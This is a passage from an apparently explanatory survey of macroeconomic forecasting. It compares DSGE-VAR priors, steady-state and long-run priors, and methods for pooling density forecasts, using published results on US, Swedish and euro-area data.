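| 1 | 17.3 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 7.3 | −7.6 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | −1.9 |
| 8 | 12.4 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 8.4 | −0.2 |
| 12 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

The DSGE-VAR was more accurate than the unrestricted VAR for every variable and horizon. Its advantage over the Minnesota prior was very small one quarter ahead, but grew to 21.6% for output growth and 10.1% for inflation four years ahead. The Minnesota prior was better for the interest rate until about the tenth quarter. Interest rates move slowly, so a prior that favours no change suits them well.

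These results are encouraging, but they share the hindsight problem described in the previous section. The model dates from the early 2000s, and Del Negro and Schorfheide centred their prior for the central bank's response to inflation on values from John Taylor's work in the 1990s. They also did not test whether the differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and they warn that the results are specific to this DSGE model and this VAR.

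### Why a moderate weight works best

Del Negro and Schorfheide also repeated the forecasts with fixed values of λ from zero to infinity. Accuracy for the three variables together rises as λ increases from zero, is almost level between about 0.5 and 5, and then falls sharply as λ approaches infinity.

The cause is the trade-off between bias and variance. In the first section's made-up example, the theory has a constant error of 0.2 and the regression has noise of 0.3. Suppose the forecaster combines them with a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on the theory. The RMSE is 0.30 when λ is zero, falls to 0.17 when λ is 2.25, and rises to 0.20 as λ goes to infinity. At first, more weight on the theory removes a lot of noise and adds little bias. Once λ passes 2.25, the added bias raises the error by more than the reduced noise lowers it.

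Forecast accuracy is almost flat across the middle values of λ, so a rough choice is good enough. A forecaster who picks λ = 1 when the best value is 2 loses very little accuracy. The marginal data density was also almost flat between 0.5 and 2, so the data could not identify a precise value.

The best λ tended to be higher for forecasts further ahead. To forecast several quarters ahead, a VAR applies its coefficients repeatedly, which magnifies any errors in them. In a model with a single coefficient of 0.90, about 19% of today's deviation from average remains after 16 quarters. If the regression estimates the coefficient at 0.95 instead, the model forecasts that 44% will remain. One quarter ahead, the same error changes the forecast by only five percentage points of the deviation. A prior that makes the coefficient estimates less variable therefore helps more at long horizons, as long as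 the theory is not too badly wrong about the long run.

### A larger model

Del Negro and Schorfheide later joined Smets and Wouters to apply the method to a version of the Smets-Wouters model. They used the model's seven series and estimated each VAR on 120 quarters. At 58 dates from late 1985 to early 2000, they made forecasts up to two years ahead. The chosen λ was between 0.75 and 1.25, so the theory again had about as much influence as the real data.

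The next table shows the percentage by which the DSGE-VAR reduced the RMSE compared with an unrestricted VAR, first with λ at its chosen value and then with λ = ∞. Negative numbers again mean less accurate forecasts.

| Variable | Chosen λ, 1 quarter ahead | Chosen λ, 8 quarters | λ = ∞, 1 quarter ahead | λ = ∞, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 16 | 14 | 1 | −103 |
| Consumption | −7 | 22 | −16 | 12 |
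| Investment | 18 | −17 | −4 | −158 |
| Hours worked | 10 | 1 | −14 | −127 |
| Real wages | 8 | 18 | 7 | 37 |
| Inflation | 11 | 37 | 8 | 30 |
| Interest rate | 27 | 9 | 28 | 17 |
| All seven together | 11 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Moderate use of the theory improved most of the forecasts. Imposing it in full made the forecasts of some variables much worse, with an RMSE for output two years ahead about twice that of the unrestricted VAR. Del Negro and colleagues blame the theory's assumption that output, consumption, investment and real wages all grow at the same rate in the long run. In the data, their ratios drift. If investment has risen as a share of output and stays high, a model that forecasts a return to the old share will make larger errors at longer horizons. The DSGE-VAR with the chosen λ partly shares this problem, which explains its poor long-run forecasts of investment.

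The unrestricted VAR is a weak benchmark here, as in many of the comparisons in the previous section. Each of its equations had 32 coefficients to estimate from 120 observations, so almost any constraint on them would have helped. The forecasting test did not include the Minnesota prior.

The study's main aim was to measure how wrong the theory is. Economists had been doing this by comparing the DSGE model with a VAR that had a very loose prior, which amounts to comparing the two ends of the range of λ. This comparison gave unstable results. The odds were about 150 to 1 in favour of the DSGE model on data from 1974 to 2004, but more than a million to one against it on data from 1970 to 2000, although the two samples share 26 of their 30 years. Sims had warned in 2003 that such comparisons tend to jump between near-certainty for one model and for the other.

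Comparing results across the full range of λ gave a more stable answer. In both samples, the marginal data density peaked at a moderate λ and was far lower at either end. When Schorfheide and Sungbae An generated data from a small DSGE model, so that the theory was true by construction, the density kept rising with λ. The peak at a moderate value is therefore good evidence that the theory is partly wrong. Even so, relaxing the theory's restrictions hardly changed the estimated effects of an unexpected rise in interest rates, except that inflation reacted more slowly. Del Negro and colleagues conclude that the model's faults are too large to ignore but don't rule out using it for policy analysis.

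### Criticisms and variants

The *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* published the study in April 2007 with comments from Lawrence Christiano, Ronald Gallant, Christopher Sims, Jon Faust and Lutz Kilian. Sims had already proposed a variant of the method. He wanted the prior to be more explicit about which shocks cause which movements, and forecasters to be able to rely on a theory more for slow movements than for quarterly ones.

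Consolo, Favero and Paccagnini question the VAR as a standard of comparison. They revive an argument that economists once used against the large forecasting models of the 1960s and 1970s, that one should check whether a statistical model describes the data adequately before judging a theory against it. λ̂ depends on how far the theory is from one particular VAR. If that VAR leaves out important variables, the omission could explain some of the distance. They propose adding to the VAR a few factors, which are series that summarise the movements of many economic indicators.

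Filippeli and colleagues object that a single λ applies to the whole theory. A DSGE model predicts both how the economy responds over time and how large the surprises are. If a forecaster's assumptions about the surprises are wrong, the data will favour a low λ, and the forecaster will also lose good information about the responses. Their version has separate settings for the VAR's coefficients and for the sizes and correlations of its surprises.

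Filippeli and colleagues also argue that the original prior makes poor use of what the forecaster believes. A forecaster may be confident about how the central bank behaves but unsure how often firms change their prices. The VAR coefficients that depend mainly on the central bank should then have a tight prior, and those that depend mainly on price setting a loose one. But for a given θ, the spread of the original prior comes from the sampling error of a regression on artificial data, and it has the same pattern in every equation. Filippeli and colleagues instead draw many values of θ from the forecaster's prior, calculate the VAR coefficients that each one implies, and base the new prior's spread on how much those coefficients vary.

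To test the method, they simulated data from a version of the Smets-Wouters model and deliberately gave the prior the wrong sizes for the shocks. The method consistently reduced the theory's influence on the surprises while often keeping a fairly strong prior on the coefficients. On average, it fitted the simulated data better than the original DSGE-VAR. Results with real US data also indicated that the theory was wrong about the surprises. With the extra flexibility, the posterior no longer has an exact formula and takes more computing. They also had to discard some of the links between coefficients that the theory implies, because their application has only 25 theory parameters for 75 VAR coefficients, too few for each coefficient to vary independently.

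### Does the theory need to be true?

Shrinkage, which means pulling many uncertain coefficients towards sensible values, usually improves forecasts even when those values have no basis in economics. The success of the DSGE-VAR might therefore be weak evidence for the theory behind it.

The 2004 results support this suspicion for short horizons. One quarter ahead, the DSGE-VAR's RMSE for growth was 17.3% lower than the unrestricted VAR's, but only 1.1% lower than that of the VAR with the Minnesota prior. The Minnesota prior therefore reduced the error by about 16.4%, nearly all of the gain, without using any economic theory. For the interest rate, it reduced the error by about 14%, almost twice as much as the DSGE prior did.

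In the study of the larger model, Del Negro and colleagues ran a more direct test, repeating the exercise with two simplified theories. One left out habit formation, the assumption that households judge their consumption against their past consumption. The other left out indexation, the assumption that firms and workers who cannot reset their prices and wages raise them partly in line with past inflation. With λ at its best value, the full theory reduced forecast errors one quarter ahead by about 10% compared with the unrestricted VAR. The theory without indexation reduced them by 11%, and the one without habits by 10%.

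But the theory without habits was clearly worse in other ways. Its marginal data density was far lower, and when Del Negro and colleagues imposed each theory in full, its forecasts were about 2% worse than the unrestricted VAR's, while those from the other two theories were about 3% better. At a moderate λ, the real data corrected most of its faults. This is reassuring for a forecaster who is unsure of the theory, but it also means that good forecasts from a DSGE-VAR are weak evidence that its theory is right.

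Tests at the European Central Bank (ECB) also suggest that, in normal times, a well-built statistical prior can do at least as well as one from theory. Warne, Coenen and Christoffel, in *Marginalized predictive likelihood comparisons of linear Gaussian state-space models*, compared density forecasts for the euro area from 1999 to 2011 using a DSGE model, a DSGE-VAR, a Bayesian VAR and a random walk. The Bayesian VAR generally forecast best, although its performance deteriorated substantially when the Great Recession began, especially at longer horizons. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Forecasting with DSGE models*, found that a large Bayesian VAR could also outperform the ECB's main DSGE model, which kept overestimating wages.

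Long-run growth is the main exception. Four years ahead, the DSGE-VAR's growth forecasts were 21.6% more accurate than those with the Minnesota prior, and the figures imply that the Minnesota prior did about 3% worse than no prior. Shrinkage alone cannot explain this gap, so something in the DSGE prior helped that the Minnesota prior lacked.

The theory may improve the forecasts because it correctly describes how growth, inflation and interest rates affect each other. A simpler explanation is that all the artificial observations have the same average growth rate, so they pull the VAR's long-run forecast towards a plausible constant. The Minnesota prior usually leaves the long-run average almost unconstrained. That average matters a great deal for cumulative growth, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in average quarterly growth adds up to about 1.6% of output after four years.

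A forecaster could test this explanation by giving a purely statistical prior the same anchor and seeing how much of the DSGE-VAR's advantage remained. If most of the advantage disappeared, the useful part of the theory would be its assumption of steady trend growth, which improves forecasts only while the trend stays roughly the same.

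## Should theory get more weight over the long run?

Restricting a model's long-run behaviour often improves its forecasts. Economic theory can help choose the restrictions, because it clearly implies which variables grow together. It is much less useful for predicting how fast they grow, because standard DSGE models take trend growth as given. The DSGE-VAR cannot separate these two kinds of knowledge, because its single prior weight λ gives the theory the same credibility for next quarter's inflation as for output in ten years.

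### Slow and fast movements

Sims observed in 2006 that economists seem to trust DSGE models more about slow movements than about fast ones, citing how central banks built their models. The Bank of England's 2005 quarterly model had a DSGE "core" that the Bank's economists largely shielded from the data. Other equations, fitted more freely, described how the economy moved around the path the core implied. Sims found the same idea, in less explicit form, in the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model and in several models that followed the Bank of Canada's example. In Bayesian terms, such a core is a prior on the long run so tight that data can hardly change it.

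Sims proposed a way to make this trust explicit and adjustable. Like the DSGE-VAR, his method adds artificial observations, but each one represents a pattern in which the past values of one variable rise and fall at a particular speed. In the slowest pattern, the variable stays the same distance from its trend in every quarter the VAR looks back on. In the fastest, it alternates between high and low every quarter. Each artificial observation pulls the VAR towards the DSGE model's response to that pattern.

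A parameter called ω (omega) reduces the influence of the faster waves. If ω is zero, all waves count equally. If ω is 1, a wave three times as fast as another gets an artificial observation one third the size, and because regressions work with squares, that wave has only a ninth of the influence. The forecaster can then rely on theory for the general direction of the economy and on data for the changes from one quarter to the next.

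The idea had some practical support, because users of the Minnesota prior had already found that their VARs forecast better when the prior constrained slow movements more tightly. But Sims's 2006 draft did not include a forecasting test, so the evidence comes from two simpler methods.

### A prior on the steady state

The steady state of a VAR is the set of values that its forecasts approach once the effects of current conditions have faded. For growth, it is the trend. Villani (2009), in *Steady-state priors for vector autoregressions*, remarks that economists usually claim to know the steady state fairly well, but that existing methods gave them no way to use this knowledge. In the ordinary equation for a single variable,

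yₜ = c + ayₜ₋₁ + eₜ

the steady state is c/(1 − a). If c is 0.8 and a is 0.6, long-run growth is 2%. If a is 0.7 instead, it is 2.7%. A forecaster who chooses separate priors for c and a therefore ends up with a prior for long-run growth that nobody deliberately chose. Villani wrote the model in terms of distances from the steady state, μ (mu):

yₜ − μ = a(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ

The forecaster can now put a prior directly on μ. Suppose growth is 4% this year, a is 0.6, and fifteen years of data give an estimate for μ of 3%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, while the forecaster's prior for μ is 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. Weighting the two by their precision gives the prior sixteen times as much influence as the data, so the combined estimate is about 2.06%. The forecast for growth h years ahead is μ + aʰ(4 − μ).

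| Years ahead | Forecast with the prior (%) | Forecast from data alone (%) | Weight of the steady state in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 40% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 64% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 92% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 99% |

Next year's forecast still depends mostly on this year's growth, but the forecast for the tenth year is almost exactly the prior. Without the prior, forecast output after ten years would be about 8% higher.

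New data would change this forecast very slowly. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample length, so the forecaster would need sixteen times as much data, or 240 years, for the data to count as much as the prior. Ankargren, Unosson and Yang (2020) point out in *A Flexible Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregression with a Steady-State Prior* that the prior can keep long-run forecasts reasonable even if the forecaster estimates the model in an unusual period. But if trend growth really had risen to 3%, the same prior would keep the forecast from fully reflecting the change for decades.

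### How well steady-state priors forecast

Villani tested the method on Sweden, which had recently been through the kind of change the method handles well. Sweden gave up its fixed exchange rate in November 1992 and adopted a 2% inflation target two months later, so much of the data came from a period of higher inflation and interest rates. He centred the priors on the steady state he expected under the new policy, but for the earlier years he allowed higher inflation and interest rates with the same long-run growth. From 1999 to 2005, this model forecast the Swedish variables considerably better than a VAR with the Minnesota prior or one with no prior.

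Malin Adolfson and colleagues at Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, compared a similar VAR with the bank's DSGE model in 2007. The VAR forecast inflation better up to five quarters ahead, and the DSGE model did better at seven and eight quarters. Both were more accurate than the bank's official inflation forecasts. The VAR also forecast interest rates better at every horizon. For GDP growth, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the official forecasts were better than both except at six to eight quarters.

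In 2010, Meredith Beechey and Pär Österholm tested a one-variable version on inflation in six countries. Compared with ordinary autoregressions, it greatly improved the forecasts for Australia, New Zealand and Sweden, helped less in Canada and did not help in the United Kingdom. For the United States, they had to assume an inflation target because the Federal Reserve had no official one at the time. The US forecasts improved greatly when they assumed a constant target, but not at all when they assumed one that shifted in 1993.

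Ankargren and colleagues tested the prior on thirteen US series, using the figures available at each date, and found that it generally made forecasts more accurate. Gustafsson and Villani (2025), in *Variational inference for steady-state BVARs*, report that many studies have found substantial improvements and that central banks use the method routinely. The Riksbank uses it in one of its main forecasting models.

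Ankargren and colleagues note that the benefits are larger when the forecaster's beliefs about the steady state are accurate and fairly confident. Such beliefs are easiest to form about inflation in a country with a credible target, because the central bank announces the steady state and tries to bring it about, whereas no institution can do the same for trend growth.

### Which variables share a trend

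A steady-state prior requires a forecaster to specify long-run values. The prior developed in *Priors for the Long Run* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2017) requires only a view about which variables grow together. In most DSGE models, output, consumption and investment share a trend driven by technological progress, so the ratios of consumption and investment to output should be stable in the long run. Models with very different accounts of recessions and inflation share this prediction, so a forecaster can use it without choosing one complete DSGE model.

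The prior addresses a kind of overfitting that is especially harmful in long forecasts. A VAR treats the history of each series as the path it would have followed from its first few values without shocks, plus the effects of the shocks. Standard estimates attribute far too much of the history to that path. Giannone and colleagues estimated a seven-variable VAR on US data from 1955 to 1994. Their estimates implied that someone who knew the coefficients in 1955 could have predicted most of the later rise and fall in interest rates, and even the extremely low rates around 2010. The Minnesota prior hardly reduced the problem.

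More data would not solve the problem either. Giannone and colleagues considered a random walk without drift, for which the best forecast is always the latest value. Even with extremely long samples, an autoregression fitted to such a series would attribute more than half of its variation to a predictable path about two thirds of the time.

To reduce this overfitting, they put a prior on how the levels of the variables affect their growth. For example, a VAR with only the logarithms of output (Y) and investment (I) can predict growth from the common trend, Y + I, and from the ratio, which in logarithms is I − Y. The prior shrinks both effects towards zero, but shrinks the effect of the trend more. If investment is unusually high relative to output, the model can still forecast a correction. If both are high, the prior makes the model less likely to forecast a fall, because the theory predicts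 that they will keep growing together.

The prior for each effect has a standard deviation equal to a parameter φ (phi) divided by the size of the combination at the start of the sample. If Y starts at 5.5 and I at 4, the trend starts at 9.5 and the ratio at −1.5. If φ is the same for both, the prior's standard deviation is about six times as large for the ratio as for the trend. The data help set each φ, so a theoretical prediction that fits them badly can get less weight.

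Giannone and colleagues then made forecasts from one quarter to ten years ahead and evaluated them over 1985 to 2013. In a VAR of output, consumption and investment, their prior produced more accurate forecasts than the Minnesota prior for all three variables. The gains became visible two to three years ahead and were large from five years on. The prior also outperformed a model that imposed the common trend with certainty, which agrees with the DSGE-VAR finding that theory helps more as a prior than as a strict restriction.

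Investment tended to return to its usual share of output, as the theory predicted, and models with the new prior forecast it much better than models that gave each variable its own trend. But consumption rose as a share of output after 1980, which the theory did not predict. Berben, in *Priors for the long run*, a set of comments on the study, observed that assuming a stable consumption ratio did not seem to improve long-run forecasts of consumption. He also cited Karl Whelan's 2003 finding that US spending on investment and consumption had grown at the same rate in dollars, but that the quantity of investment had grown faster because durable goods kept getting relatively cheaper. The ratio's stability can therefore depend on whether the forecaster measures spending or quantities.

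When Giannone and colleagues modified their prior to treat the consumption ratio as trending, the forecasts improved for every variable and horizon. They acknowledge that this choice may require looking at the data first, so the improvement partly reflects hindsight.

The results were more mixed when they added hours worked, labour income, inflation and the interest rate. Their prior still generally improved on the Minnesota prior, most of all for consumption, inflation and interest rates. But a VAR of growth rates alone, which ignores the ratios, was better at forecasting output, consumption and labour income. Its forecasts were about as accurate as extending each series at its average past growth rate.

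Most of the loss in accuracy came from forecasts made in the late 1970s. High inflation had usually preceded weak growth, so with inflation at a record high, the VARs estimated in levels predicted a very deep and long slump, but the recession of the early 1980s ended fairly quickly. When Giannone and colleagues prevented the common trend in inflation and interest rates from affecting the other variables, the output forecasts came close to those of the growth-rate VAR, but the inflation forecasts got worse.

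### Long-run numbers from surveys

When theory does not supply a long-run value, a forecaster can take one from surveys of professional forecasters. Jonathan Wright centred his prior for the steady states of a VAR on survey expectations for five to ten years ahead. According to Del Negro and Schorfheide, this was particularly helpful for inflation, because the surveys captured changes in its long-run level that a fixed average would have missed.

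In their own tests on the Smets-Wouters model, described in the second section, surveys of long-run inflation slightly improved the forecasts, but surveys of long-run growth made them worse.

Del Negro and Schorfheide treated the growth surveys as a direct measure of what the people in the model expect. They subtracted recent population growth from the ten-year GDP forecasts to get growth per head, then set the result equal to the model's average forecast for the next 40 quarters. To let this average change over time, they added a slowly changing component to productivity growth. When the surveys became more optimistic, the estimate of this component rose, and so did the growth forecasts.

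Forecasts of consumption, investment and real wages also became much less accurate. In the model, these series share a trend with output, so a mistake about the trend affects all four. Del Negro and Schorfheide attribute the poor results only partly to optimistic surveys. The model may have amplified the optimism, because households who expect to be richer in the future spend more now, which raises the growth forecast for the next few quarters.

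### Where trend growth comes from

Trend growth in the Smets-Wouters model is a single parameter, γ (gamma). Growth in output, consumption, investment and real wages each equals γ plus fluctuations that average out over time. The model does not explain the value of γ. A forecaster could set it at 4% a quarter, or about 17% a year, and the model would still predict that all four grow at the same average rate. Del Negro and Schorfheide added a slowly changing component that lets productivity growth vary, but random shocks drive that component, and the model does not explain them either.

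Even the prediction of stable ratios comes partly from past data. Giannone and colleagues note that economists designed some of the basic principles of DSGE models to match regularities of economic growth that Nicholas Kaldor listed in 1961, mostly from data before the Second World War. The models' long-run predictions would therefore be least reliable if the economy stopped following those regularities.

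In some economic models, productivity depends on what firms do. An influential example is Diego Comin and Mark Gertler's *Medium-Term Business Cycles* (2006). In their model, firms spend money on research to create new technologies and then on putting them into use. A recession reduces the profits firms expect from new technology, so they cut both kinds of spending, and productivity grows more slowly for years. Conventional methods would count such a slowdown as a change in the trend, but Comin and Gertler include it in a longer cycle by studying fluctuations that last up to 50 years.

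Later work used such models to explain particular slumps. Comin, Gertler, Diego Anzoategui and Joseba Martinez estimated in 2019 that weak demand caused a significant part of the fall in US productivity after the 2008 crisis. By contrast, *Growth, Slowdowns, and Recoveries* (2019), by Francesco Bianchi, Howard Kung and Gonzalo Morales, used a model to estimate that firms' difficulty in raising money from shareholders during the 2001 recession caused a longer and more severe slowdown than the 2008 recession did.

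These models improve on the standard ones by linking recessions to later productivity, but they still depend on past data for the long-run growth rate. If a slump reduces productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 1% for four years, output ends up about 2% below its previous path and may stay there. A standard model with a fixed trend would miss this loss. Growth then returns to 1.5%, because modellers usually choose the productivity of research so that steady growth matches its historical average. A forecaster who expects research to become more productive can change that parameter and calculate the effect on growth, but must choose the size of the change.

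Real-time forecasting tests of these models, like those run on the Smets-Wouters model, are hard to find. Economists have mainly used the models to explain past slumps. Their long-run predictions would also be hard to test, because official quarterly figures for US GDP begin in 1947 and cover fewer than two of the 50-year cycles that Comin and Gertler include.

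## Does pooling the forecasts of separate models work better than choosing one?

Pooling usually works better, because forecasters can rarely tell in advance which model will do best. In calm periods, a pool is seldom much more accurate than the best single model, but when a favoured model fails, the pool loses far less accuracy than that model does. The best way to set the weights is less clear, since equal weights have beaten more elaborate methods in some tests and done badly in others.

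Unlike the methods in the last two sections, a pool leaves each model unchanged, so a forecaster can combine models that use different data or that different teams maintain.

### Four ways to set the weights

The formula for a pool of n density forecasts is

p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … + wₙpₙ(y)

Here p₁(y) is the first model's probability density at the outcome y, and w₁ is that model's weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to one.

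Bayesian model averaging treats each weight as the probability that the model is the true one. The forecaster might start with 50% for each of two models and then update the weights after every outcome by Bayes' theorem:

new wᵢ = wᵢpᵢ(y) / p(y)

If one model gave the outcome twice the density that its rival did, its odds relative to that rival double. These changes multiply over time, so a model whose densities are only 10% higher each quarter has 99% of the weight after twelve years.

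The optimal static pool, which Hall and Mitchell proposed in 2007 and John Geweke and Gianni Amisano developed in 2011, uses the weights that would have given the pool the highest total log score so far:

choose w₁, …, wₙ to maximise Σₛ log[w₁p₁(yₛ) + … + wₙpₙ(yₛ)]

The sum runs over all past quarters s. The pool is static because the method assumes the best weights never change, although forecasters recalculate them as new outcomes arrive.

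Equal weights need no estimation at all:

wᵢ = 1/n

The dynamic pool, which Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2014), in *Dynamic Prediction Pools*, developed for two models, lets the weight drift over time. In quarter t the first model's weight is

wₜ = Φ(xₜ), where xₜ = (1 − ρ)μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²)σεₜ

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. An x of 0 gives a weight of 50%, and an x of 1 gives 84%. The shock ε is random, μ sets the level to which x tends to return, σ sets how far it tends to stray, and ρ sets how long a change lasts. If ρ is 1, the weight never changes and the pool is static. The forecaster cannot observe x but can estimate it from the densities that the models gave to past outcomes, and recent quarters count most in that estimate when ρ is below 1.

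### An example with one bad quarter

Suppose model A gives densities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 to four successive quarterly outcomes, and model B gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Model A does better in the first three quarters and much worse in the fourth. The table shows the product of the four densities for each method, and a higher product means a higher total log score.

| Method | Weight on A in the fourth quarter | Product of the four densities |
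|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 100% | 0.0013 |
| Model B alone | 0% | 0.0024 |
| Model averaging | 94% | 0.0018 |
| Optimal static pool, updated each quarter | 100% | 0.0009 |
| Dynamic pool with ρ = 1, μ = 0, σ = 1 | 69% | 0.0051 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 0.0066 |
| Best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight | 61% | 0.0069 |

Model averaging raises A's weight from 50% to 71%, then 86%, then 94%. The fourth outcome therefore gets a density of only 0.94 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.3, or about 0.027, compared with 0.155 under equal weights. The updated static pool does even worse because it puts 100% of the weight on A, which was the best choice in hindsight until A failed. The dynamic pool does better because it uses the mean of all plausible weights instead of the single best one. A lower ρ would bring its weights closer to 50%.

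Weighting two models equally limits the damage when one of them fails. The pool always gives an outcome at least half the density that the better model gave it, so it scores very badly in a quarter only if both models fail. But the pool scores slightly lower than A whenever A does well. In this example, the equal pool scores higher on average than A alone only if A fails more often than about once in nine quarters.

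### Does one of the models have to be true?

Model averaging assumes that one of the models is the true description of the economy and that the forecaster doesn't know which. Geweke and Amisano (2012) emphasise in *Prediction with Misspecified Models* that pooling does not need this assumption. It makes sense to look for the true model and discard the rest if there is one, but if all the models are wrong in different ways, one with a worse record may still account for a risk that the best one misses.

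In the example, model averaging has a product of 0.0018, the average of the two models' own products. This is always true when the starting weights are equal, so model averaging cannot beat the better model over a full record. A pool with fixed weights, however, can beat both models, as the equal pool does here.

Geweke and Amisano give a more realistic illustration. Their first model describes the data well most of the time but gives a probability below 0.1% to a range of high values that occur about 5% of the time. Their second model is much too spread out and puts a quarter of its probability on events that almost never happen. After 100 observations, the expected log scores are −269.1 for the first model and −307.5 for the second, so model averaging gives the second a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The optimal pool gives it a weight of 9%, which raises the expected score to −230.3, close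 to the −225.3 that a forecaster who knew the true distribution would expect.

### Three models from 1966 to 2011

The best-known test on macroeconomic data is Amisano and Geweke's *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models* (2012). They used the Smets-Wouters DSGE model, a VAR with a Minnesota prior, and a dynamic factor model, which explains many series by a few common influences. Each model forecast the seven Smets-Wouters series one quarter ahead, for 184 quarters. The factor model also used stock returns, unemployment, money growth and two interest-rate spreads.

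The table shows total log scores. Model averaging and the optimal pool restart from equal weights in each period, so their scores for the three periods do not add up to their scores for the whole sample.

| Method | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2011 | 1966–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | −540.7 | −438.0 | −105.2 | −1083.9 |
| DSGE model | −559.7 | −436.6 | −100.8 | −1097.0 |
| VAR | −609.1 | −410.9 | −102.5 | −1122.4 |
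| Model averaging | −541.8 | −412.0 | −101.7 | −1085.0 |
| Optimal pool, updated each quarter | −530.0 | −407.6 | −104.7 | −1043.4 |
| Equal weights | −526.1 | −411.4 | −99.3 | −1036.7 |

A different model was best in each period. The VAR was by far the worst until 1984 and then clearly the best until 2007, so a forecaster who chose a model in 1985 based on past performance would have rejected the VAR just as it became the best. Model averaging had the same problem, because by early 1972 it had put more than 99% of the weight on the factor model, and the weight stayed there.

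The equally weighted pool gave the actual outcomes a density 41.9% higher, on average, than the three individual models did. The gain was about 29% over the factor model, the best of the three over the whole period.

Amisano and Geweke found that fully accounting for uncertainty about the parameters separately raised the average density given to the outcomes by 50.4%. Forecasters often use only the most probable parameter values, as if they knew them exactly. Averaging the forecasts over all plausible values gives a wider distribution, which scores better when something unusual happens. The gain was 31 log points for the DSGE model, which has 39 parameters, and 143 for the VAR, which has more than 200. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, however, the wider distributions scored slightly worse for both models. Pooling the models and accounting for parameter uncertainty together more than doubled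 the average density.

These results cover only forecasts one quarter ahead, and Amisano and Geweke used revised data that forecasters did not have at the time. They doubt that using the original figures would change their main findings.

The pool's advantage came largely from the worst quarters, when the models differed most. The factor model usually did best in these quarters, but the DSGE model did best in the last quarter of 2008. Removing the factor model from the equal pool would have lowered its score by 32 points. Removing either of the other models would have lowered it by about 12, even though both had lower individual scores. Adding a second, similar VAR improved the pool only slightly.

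### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the score for 1966 to 2011 by only 0.14 points over equal weights. They were 32% for the factor model, 30% for the DSGE model and 38% for the VAR. A pool's score changes little as the weights move around the middle of their range and drops sharply only when a useful model's weight gets close to zero. Estimating the weights could therefore add almost nothing here, and errors in the estimates lowered the score by nearly seven points.

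Economists call the frequent success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes the explanation that better weights often improve forecasts too little to make up for the error in estimating them. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, add that the usual tests often cannot detect a real difference between two sets of weights, so finding no significant improvement is weak evidence that equal weights are as good. They also find that estimating the weights more efficiently, where this is feasible, avoids the problem.

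### Financial frictions and the 2008 crisis

Changing the weights can help when the economy shifts between conditions that suit different models. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide compared two versions of the Smets-Wouters model, both with the drifting inflation target described in the second section. One had no credit market. In the other, called the friction model here, banks lent to entrepreneurs and charged them higher interest rates when the risk of default rose. The friction model also used data on the spread between yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and government bonds.

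Both models forecast average growth and inflation over the next four quarters, using the data available at each date from 1992 to 2011. The friction model was less accurate in calm times, usually by a small margin, but more accurate after the dot-com crash and much more accurate in the Great Recession.

In January 2009, nearly four months after Lehman Brothers failed, the model without frictions put the most likely growth rate for the next four quarters at about 4.5%. Actual growth was below −3%, and the friction model's forecast was only slightly too optimistic. *Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* (2015), a post by the same economists on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the friction model predicted output in the last quarter of 2008 as well as the Blue Chip consensus did.

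The friction model did not predict the crisis. By January 2009 the spread had already widened, and the model could use that information. Del Negro and colleagues calculated these forecasts later, although they point out that all the model's ingredients were public before 2008. As far as they know, no policymaker was using such a model at the time, perhaps partly because it had forecast less well in calm years.

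The next table shows how much weight two of the methods put on the friction model, using only information available at the time.

| Date | Dynamic pool | Model averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Below 50% | Close to 0% |
| 2003–2004 | About 70% | Close to 100% |
| 2006 | About 40% | Slightly below 100% |
| End of 2008 | About 50% | Close to 100% |
| 2010 | About 80% | Close to 100% |

The static pool's weight jumped between the extremes in the 1990s, when it was estimated from few forecasts. After 2002 it moved in the same direction as the dynamic pool's weight, but more slowly, and it was still rising at the end of 2009, when the dynamic pool's had stopped. Model averaging appears to have favored the right model for 2008, but a small change in the data reversed the result. Leaving out financial data for the current quarter put its weight on the friction model close to zero before the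 crisis.

The estimates of ρ were mostly between 0.75 and 0.95. At 0.85, half of a shift in x remains after about four quarters. The pool's weights can still adjust only after a forecast has been scored, which takes a year for a four-quarter forecast. The 50% weight on the friction model at the end of 2008 therefore reflected earlier results, and the pool was useful mainly because it had not ruled that model out. The pooled forecast had two peaks, one for a recession and one for strong growth, so a policymaker would at least have seen the risk of a recession.

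Over the whole period, the dynamic pool beat model averaging by 4 to 5 log points and the static pool by 5 to 6, depending on the dynamic pool's settings. It beat equal weights by only 1.3 to 2.3 points over 78 forecasts, which means the average density it assigned to the actual outcomes was 2% to 3% higher. A reader of the Liberty Street Economics post objected that the weight had shifted too few times to give much confidence about the next shift. The objection is fair, because the sample contains only two episodes of financial turmoil.

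A pool can also help with policy choices. Del Negro and colleagues asked what would have happened from January 2009 if the Fed had responded directly to hours worked. Both models predicted higher growth. The friction model predicted that inflation would rise by about one percentage point, while the other model's prediction was very uncertain but included a possible fall. A policymaker could have relied on the growth effect whichever model was right, but would have needed the pool's weights on the two models to judge the risk to inflation.

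### Newer tests

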